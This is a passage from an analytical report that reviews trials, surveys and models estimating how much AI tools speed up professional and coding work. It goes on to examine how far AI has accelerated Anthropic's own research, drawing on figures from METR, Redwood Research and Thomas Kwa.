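For the denominator, METR counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if several agents were running, so parallel work raises the ratio.

The factor ranged from about 1.5× to 13× across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This suggests running several agents can save a lot of time, though it may also mean that this person had more work that agents could do alone.

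METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. In a check of 34 of the AI model's time estimates, most were too long, though they were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. When staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was below METR's figure for that person. The denominator may also be too small, because it leaves out any ten-minute window in which someone only read the agent's work.

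The transcripts also leave out work that people did without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with a 4× saving and four hours in meetings with none. Without AI, the same day's work would take

4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours

so the overall factor is 20/8, or 2.5×.

### Why speed rises more than value

The estimates range from 1.04× to 13× partly because they measure different things. People change which tasks they do when a tool makes some tasks faster, and METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure the result: comparing times on the tasks people did before AI, comparing times on the tasks they choose once they have it, and comparing the value of everything they produce in the same hours.

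METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the value of the day's work rises from 4 to 5.66. METR also works out a case in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

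| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 1.33× | 1.67× |
| Value | 1.41× | 2.24× |
| Speed on new tasks | 1.5× | 3× |

To see why value falls in the middle, let AI cut the time for a task from t₀ to t₁ hours, and let the worker do x₀ of these tasks a day before AI and x₁ after. METR's mathematical companion note shows that

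(t₀ − t₁) × x₀ ≤ gain in value, measured in hours ≤ (t₀ − t₁) × x₁

In the first case, the gain is worth between 2 and 4 hours. An engineer who still wrote only the four old pull requests would save half an hour on each, so the gain is at least 2 hours. It is less than the 4 hours that half an hour on all eight would add up to, because the engineer wasn't writing the extra pull requests when they took an hour each, so they must be worth less than that.

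The gap widens as AI gets faster at particular tasks. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the week building small websites that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't speed up. The academic's speed on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9×, even if the websites add almost nothing to the research. METR calls jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". In part of the transcript study, one staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand.

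The order in the table depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. Developers in the first trial misjudged this badly, and someone who switches to tasks where AI seems fast but isn't could lose value. The survey's medians follow the predicted order, with a larger gain in speed than in value. The transcripts measure speed only on new tasks done with AI, so they should give some of the highest figures. The follow-up trial's mix of tasks probably falls between the old and new mixes, because developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI.

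### Better designs and their first results

METR's proposals include running shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. This should reduce refusals, but the cost rises as AI improves. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, forbidding AI adds 18 hours of work, or $2,700 at the first trial's pay rate.

Another proposal is to assign each person to work either with or without AI on all tasks, so that they have no reason to hold back particular ones. METR warns that even more developers would then refuse to join, and that the estimates would be less precise. One way to avoid the refusals is to recruit people who don't yet use the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that did this, giving 400 researchers two months of Claude Code. Half a year later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group,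 but had not submitted or posted any more papers.

People who have not adopted a tool may be those with the least to gain from it, so this design probably still understates the benefit for enthusiasts. In the control group, 35% used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code, so the trial compared more AI use with less. Papers may also take longer than six months to appear.

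METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, which removed the choice of tasks. It also gave everyone AI and randomly assigned only the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

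Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and comparing two models is close to what estimating a growth rate requires. The design doesn't measure either model's uplift over working by hand. That could be estimated by chaining such comparisons back to an old trial with a no-AI group, but the errors would compound. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical score, much like a benchmark, and participants had not chosen it from their own work. A 1.8× gain on that task could be much smaller for maintainers working on code they know well.

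Records of ordinary work cover far more people but lack random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had other AI coding tools, so the estimate covers the gain from adding command-line agents, not from AI as a whole. They also caution that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value those requests deliver.

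Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output beyond the writing of code, to software releases and app use. They matched each AI adopter on GitHub with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who currently appear not to use AI may use it privately. Adopting all the generations of tools they studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the review and other human work needed before software can ship. More new apps also appeared on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them.

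## Whether trials with better models find larger gains

To compare worker uplift with the rate of progress on benchmarks, researchers need to know how fast uplift grows as models improve. They can't learn this from METR's two trials, because the participants, tasks and pay changed between them along with the AI. A cleaner method is to randomly assign people an old or a new model and give everyone the same tasks in the same period. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments of this kind.

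### Thirteen models on the same tasks

More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part in the larger experiment, which Merali (2025) describes in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average. One was to correct a junior analyst's report on Greece using two International Monetary Fund documents; others involved vendor contracts or the results of product tests. Each participant worked alone or with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama-2 to GPT-5, in a text-only chat window. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

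After adjusting for profession and task, Merali fitted

log T = α + β × m

where T is the time taken and m is the number of months from November 2022 to the model's release. The estimate of β was −0.0069, so a year of model progress changed the time by e^(12β) − 1, or −8%. At that rate speed doubles in

ln 2 / 0.0069 ≈ 100 months, or 8.4 years

The uncertainty is enormous. The 95% interval for β allows doubling times from about four years to more than a century.

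In an earlier experiment, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Access to any AI model cut the time they took by 31%. Among those with AI, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of computing used to train the model) cut the time by 12.3%, or by about 9% if one fits the logarithm of time instead. Training compute grew about 6.1× a year across the models in the later study. At that pace, the translators' time would fall by 10% a year on the first estimate and 7% on the second.

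| Measure | Change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, all professional tasks | 8% less time | 8.4 years |
| Speed, analytical tasks | 10.7% less time | 6.1 years |
| Speed, multi-step tasks with outside tools | 4.8% less time | 14 years |
| Speed, translation | 7% to 10% less time | 6.7 to 9.2 years |
| METR's time horizon since 2023 | 6.9× longer | 131 days |

The professionals' speed took about 23 times as long to double as METR's time horizon did. These rates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. If both trends are right, a tenfold increase in time horizon made these professionals about 10% faster.

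### How reliable the 8% is

The regression on release dates includes the people who had no AI, coded as if they had used a model from November 2022. The slope therefore mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one. This could matter a lot, because grades on analytical tasks rose clearly with the release date when the control group was included, but didn't rise with training compute among AI users alone.

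Merali's regression on AI users alone gives a time saving of about 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to more compute and 44% to better algorithms, but an estimate this imprecise can't support such a split. The translation study is stronger evidence of a trend, because its slope comes only from people who had AI and is statistically significant.

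The later study's headline gain from having any AI is also too high. Merali reports that AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression with task controls, so it describes one reference task, but the control group averaged $0.98 a minute. Without those controls, the gain was 50%. Even the 50% depends heavily on a few very fast workers, since someone who finishes a $15 task in five minutes earns six times as much per minute as someone who takes half an hour. Average task time fell by only 143 seconds, about 9%, and the confidence interval includes zero.

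AI clearly helped less with multi-step tasks, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or pulling data from several long documents and running statistical tests. It raised total pay by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. It is much less certain whether multi-step work also improves more slowly from year to year. The yearly savings were 4.8% for multi-step tasks and 10.7% for analytical tasks, but they become 9.6% and 10.5% when Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds. The models also had no tools of their own in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about coding agents.

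### Better drafts, same final grade

Merali also had the graders mark the models' unaided answers to the analytical tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's grade by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models scored above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved on the weak models' answers but submitted worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Many would have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

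Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, says the experiment wasn't designed to explain this. Participants may not have recognized a better answer, or may have written prompts that left out part of the assignment. Either would keep gains in capability from reaching the finished work. Other studies suggest the problem is common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers 54 experiments that compared a person working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse, or 0.20 without the outliers.

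A model that does a task well may still be bad at helping others do it. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), models wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the task. The model that did best on its own gave the best advice on only two of seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice. People may use advice more sensibly than a weak model does, so this evidence is only suggestive.

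Programming offers a more direct comparison with benchmark scores. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short problems, either without AI or with one of several models.

| Change of chat model | Gain in benchmark score | Gain in programmers' speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CodeLlama to large CodeLlama | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
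| Large CodeLlama to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The much larger gain in score brought a smaller gain in speed, though with about 30 people per model, the second estimate could easily have missed a real improvement. Mozannar and colleagues later added GPT-4o and found no significant difference between it and GPT-3.5, but they didn't randomly assign people to that group. The programmers had to describe the problems before the models could see them, so some of the work stayed the same however good the model was.

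These studies all tested chat or autocomplete. The main evidence for a much faster trend is METR's pilot on a fixed research task. The two models it compared both came out in 2026, so its 1.8× speedup implies a doubling time of less than a year. Better models may speed up long jobs with clear goals far more than half-hour office tasks, but no experiment has yet varied the model on both kinds of work. Merali is building ECONbench, a standing panel of professionals who will repeat standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. Merali also plans experiments on research that takes several days.

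### Trials from different years

Most trials compare one AI tool with none, so they can show a trend only when trials from different years are compared. The best-known early trial, by Peng and colleagues in 2023, tested GitHub Copilot when it was an autocomplete tool. Programmers who had it wrote a small web server 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Also in 2023, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing by 40% and raised its quality by 18%.

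Companies then ran trials on their own staff. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm, each of which gave a random group of developers an autocomplete tool. Developers with the tool finished 26% more tasks. Google's internal trial measured a 21% speedup, but *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that it wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for developers' skill and familiarity with the task. Dillon, Jaffe and Immorlica (2025) studied Microsoft's office assistant at 66 firms for six months and found that workers saved about two hours a week on email. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs.

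| Participants | AI | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelance programmers | Copilot autocomplete | Speed | +55.8% | |
| 453 professionals, writing | ChatGPT, early version | Time | −40% | |
| 4,867 developers at three firms | Autocomplete | Tasks finished | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| Google engineers | Internal tools | Speed | +21% | |
| 243 programmers | GPT-3.5 | Time | −20% | |
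| 300 translators | 13 models, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Time | −31% | −48% to −14% |
| 7,137 office workers | Microsoft Copilot, 2024 | Time on email | −2 hours a week | |
| 16 open-source developers (Becker and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers (METR) | Late-2025 tools | Time | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers (METR) | Late-2025 tools | Time | −4% | −15% to +9% |
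| 500 consultants, analysts and managers | 13 models, Llama-2 to GPT-5 | Time | −9% | −23% to +5% |
| Product design | Figma Make | Time | −20% | −32% to −8% |
| 400 social scientists (Anthropic) | Claude Code | Projects started | +14% | |

The largest time savings, near the top of the table, came from trials of some of the weakest models. Almost everything else about the trials changed along with the models, so these results don't show that better AI helps less.

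In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in 14 programming studies from 2022 to 2025. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication, and the average effect stayed at around a third of a standard deviation. They suggest that raw model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. But their method is poor at detecting growth. If the effect rises steadily, the average of all studies so far rises only about half as fast, and a few large early results can hide the rise completely. Publication dates can also be misleading, because a 2026 paper may describe AI that is two years old. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), for example, reports an August 2024 trial with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba.

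### Different outcomes, workers and jobs

Even studies of the same tool may measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study uses five. Converting one measure into another is risky. A 20% cut in time per task would let people finish 25% more tasks in the same hours, but only if enough similar tasks are waiting and people don't spend the saved time on something else.

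The effect also depends on who takes part. In a study of 5,172 customer-support workers that aleximas describes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained 30 to 35%, while the top fifth barely got faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Junior developers in Cui and colleagues' trials also gained more than senior ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026) similarly found that, among 1,174 adults working on a business problem, the less educated gained substantially more.

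A likely reason is that AI supplies knowledge that experts already have. If so, a better model might help experts more once it knows things they don't. There is little sign of this among the translators so far. A tenfold increase in training compute saved 90 seconds per text for those who had been slow without AI, but only 21 seconds for the fast ones. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, but seems to have divided both by about the same average time. The percentages therefore exaggerate the difference if the slow translators still took longer with AI.

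If early trials recruit students and freelancers and later ones recruit experts, the measured gains could therefore fall from trial to trial even while the gain for each group was rising. METR's first trial came after several on less experienced people, and its developers were among the most experienced in any of these trials.

The type of task matters at least as much. Maier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, compared with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and come with clear instructions, much like benchmark problems, and participants don't have to fit their work into a large existing project, so results from these trials should follow benchmark scores most closely. Researchers still rely on short tasks because they can't assign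 hundreds of people to month-long projects. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, run by Stanford researchers at an Indian IT company in July and August 2026, fitted seven programming tasks into each three-and-a-half-hour block.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) estimate an average gain of 17% across many kinds of work, with some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in studies without random assignment. It would be easier to tell whether gains grow as models improve by repeating one trial design with new models than by adding more studies to such an average.

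### Why better models can save little time

Suppose AI can do a share s of a job, measured by the time it took before AI, and does that share k times as fast as the worker. The rest takes as long as before. The speedup for the whole job is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Even if AI finishes its share instantly, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − s). Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

| Share AI can do | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
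|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 60% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

If AI does 30% of the work, an AI ten times as fast as the worker already gives nearly the whole possible gain, so making it faster still adds almost nothing. If reading the assignment and checking the result take 10 minutes of a 26-minute task like Merali's, no model can make the worker more than 2.6 times as fast unless it also shortens those steps.

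Uplift grows mainly when AI takes over more of the job, and it grows very unevenly. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over another 5% of the original work. Going from 30% to 35% raises the limit on uplift from 1.43× to 1.54×, a gain of 8%. Going from 85% to 90% raises it from 6.7× to 10×, a gain of 50%. Steady progress on benchmarks could therefore bring small gains for years and then very large ones, so the 8.4-year doubling time is a poor forecast even if it is accurate for the models Merali tested.

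The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If they do more of what AI speeds up, their output of those things can rise far above the limit. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% rise in commits among GitHub developers. Autocomplete accounted for 40 percentage points of it, agents that work alongside the developer for another 100, and autonomous agents for the remaining 40. This was not a randomized trial, and each generation of tools brought a new way of working as well as better models. But the study used the same method for all three, and the gains from each tool followed the timing of major model launches, so it is some of the best evidence that AI's boost to coding itself is growing.

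The gain in software releases grew much less, from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all three generations. Under the simple formula, AI that does 23% of the work can bring a gain of at most 30%, even if it does that work instantly.

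## Code output and research speed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers and researchers use the company's models to build the next ones. Anthropic has published figures on how much more code they produce and how much faster they think they work, and it scores its models on its own version of the ECI. Readers can therefore compare staff output with benchmark progress at one company over the same months. But the comparison has no control group of staff working without AI, and Anthropic decides which data to publish.

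### Eight times as much code

Contributors to Anthropic's codebase merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Output per person was flat over those four years. It started rising in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

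Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, a doubling time of about two and a half months. The doubling time then rose to about six and a half months in the second quarter. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because the second-quarter figure probably covers only the first part of the quarter.

Anthropic says the 8× figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Outside Anthropic, GitHub was on course for about 14 times as many commits in 2026 as in 2025, but the world's programmers are unlikely to have become 14 times as productive in a year.

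The 8× figure is also an average, so a few very heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic divides the total by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average falls if sales staff start writing the occasional script and rises if occasional contributors stop.

### What staff report

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate their gains from AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

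METR objected to the reasoning as well, because AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including the survey.

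In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4× as much with it as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says Anthropic never made clear what the 4× meant. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, proposes a strict definition, under which a 4× uplift means Anthropic would be equally happy with AI or with staff who did everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thinks an uplift that large is very unlikely and guesses 1.55×.

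The two figures differ partly because of wording. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median gain was 3× in speed but only 1.4× to 2× in value. If Anthropic's staff were really reporting speed, their 4× would correspond, at the same ratio, to a 1.9× to 2.7× gain in value.

By October the reported figure had reached 12×. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says it came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls' question also differed from the one in the March survey, so the results can't show that the gain tripled in seven months.

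### From code to researcher output

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing from the amount of code they wrote. The simplest version of the calculation treats research output Y as a combination of code, c, and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, o:

Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. In this model that share stays the same afterwards. If AI helps only with coding, o doesn't change, and when code output rises by a factor M, research output rises by

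U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at a half because most people he asked found that reasonable. U is 2.0 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

Surprisingly, it depends much less on how well coding substitutes for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, extra code helps little unless researchers also do more of everything else. Researchers can make up for doing less of everything else by writing more code if σ is high. The formula above assumes σ = 1, and Kwa also solved a more general model for other values.

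| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

In the first row, code soon stops being the bottleneck, so researchers spend less time on it. Total code can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding 23 times as fast. Researchers have far more time for their other work, and that time produces most of the gain. In the last row, coding becomes such a good use of researchers' time that they do much more of it, so an eightfold rise in code implies only a modest gain per hour. The two effects nearly cancel.

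How closely they cancel is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, moving away from 1 changes the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. If the true rise in code were 4.4×, U would vary more widely across the same values of σ, but only from about 2.0 to 2.2.

If researchers write only code worth having, the eightfold rise also rules out the extreme case of σ = 0, in which every piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work and would need only twice as much code. But if other work really is a strict bottleneck, the 8× could instead be a sign of waste. Data on how staff divide their time would help to settle this, because the rows of the table imply very different splits between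 coding and other work.

### Wordy code, low-value code and misused time

Kwa first accounted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. In one case, researchers spent half their coding time on each kind before AI, and AI sped up the unimportant half 23× and the important half 2.8×. Researcher output then rises 2.5×. Across the mixes Kwa considers plausible, it rises 2.3× to 2.7×.

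Adjusting for wordier code lowers the estimate further. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Kwa uses 1.83 but calls the figure sketchy. Dividing the 8× increase in code by 1.83 gives 4.4×, which implies researcher output of 1.8× to 2.1×.

The quarterly figures limit how much of the increase wordier code can explain. Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code when output reached 2.5 times the old level, and that the newer models aren't much wordier than the ones before. Even if that first increase was all padding, the further 3.2-fold rise over the next two quarters would by itself imply a gain of 1.8×. But code could also get wordier as work speeds up, if researchers no longer have time to read and trim it.

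The value of low-value code is harder to estimate. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. An hour spent on such work with AI should be worth at least as much as an hour of writing core code by hand. If AI makes the work at most 25 times as fast, each piece should therefore be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would take as long to write by hand.

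That floor no longer holds if people misjudge what is worth their time. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI that slowed them down, and Kwa accepts that Anthropic's researchers may write some code because it is fun. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should be closer to a constant factor.

Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, finds a doubling of researcher output plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5×. Rush also doubts that the population is as well defined as Kwa assumes, because Anthropic's codebase includes products such as Claude Code, and an increase in product code does little for research.

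| Assumption | Useful code | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 8× | 2.8× |
| AI speeds up important code less | Below 8× | 2.3× to 2.7× |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | Below 4.4× | 1.8× to 2.1× |
| Rush's figures | About 2.5× | 1.6× |

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5×. All of these figures assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8× would become 3.2×. That could offset much of the wordiness, so around 2× to 2.5× seems reasonable for spring 2026, though 1.5× is hard to rule out.

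### From researcher output to AI progress

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so doubling their output doesn't double the pace of research. Redwood Research suggests

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour and compute are multiples of what they would otherwise have been. With compute unchanged, a 2.8× gain in researcher output makes research 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times, as fast.

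Kwa stops there, but Redwood adds another step. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms, which researchers discover, and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect directly. So

overall AI progress = 2/3 × labour^0.55 + 1/3

Under this formula, a 2.8× multiplier for researchers means a multiplier of only about 1.5× for overall AI progress. The table applies both steps to the estimates.

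| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Research progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's guess | 1.55× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Anthropic's March survey | 4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Needed to double overall progress | 5.3× | 2.5× | 2× |
| October Slack polls | 12× | 3.9× | 2.9× |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the overall figure for 2.8× between 1.2× and 1.7×.

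Anthropic seems to have used a more pessimistic formula than Redwood's. In April it said the acceleration from Mythos Preview was "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace, which fits the table. But it also estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40× if that uplift was the 4× from its survey. On Redwood's formula, a 40× uplift would make AI progress more than five times as fast. Labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a 40× uplift to bring only a doubling, slightly below the range Redwood considers plausible. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or have a third party review it.

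### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, examined research speed at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal benchmark scores and its data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, also held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

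Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. Epoch AI estimates that progress across the industry had already sped up by around the start of that baseline period, so this would be a second acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. As with METR's time horizons, stretching the scale can change a steady rise in scores into an accelerating one.

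Including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4×. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress. The 1.4× estimate is the better guide to whether the whole field has sped up, but neither figure is clearly better for judging a single company.

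Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9× and strengthened the case for a lasting change in the trend. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

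Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a statement from Anthropic alone, because METR kept control of its methods and had criticized the company's earlier reports.

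One of those criticisms concerned this number. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa describes a more hesitant private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

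### Do the size and timing agree?

If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, that would require an uplift of about 3.8× for researchers, which is close to the 4× in Anthropic's March survey and well above Kwa's 2.5×. If the 1.4× for all developers is the better estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which would require an uplift of only 2×.

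Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the same calculation in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because researchers improve only the algorithms, algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing matter equally, the required researcher uplift is the square of that, or 4× to 9×. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10×, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

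Cotra notes that this fits the 12× in the October polls surprisingly well. The match is weak support, because the calculation is very uncertain and people answered the polls with emoji. If people at Anthropic overestimate their gains as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 8×, but nobody knows whether the error is similar.

The estimates come closer together if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training runs, but experiments need computing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to expand computing for experiments in proportion. If researcher productivity and computing for experiments both rose to 2.5 times their previous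 trends, research would go 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would be twice as fast. Doubling progress would then require only Kwa's central estimate of the gain in researcher productivity, rather than 5.3×.

Under that explanation, AI accounts for less of the gain. When labour and computing rise by the same factor, labour's share of the gain is 55% on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. One could still credit AI with part of the rest, because its help may have made the extra computers worth buying. Anthropic hasn't published how much computing it uses for experiments, so the explanation remains untested.

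The timing agrees only in part. The next table applies Kwa's simplest model and Redwood's formula to the code output of each quarter.

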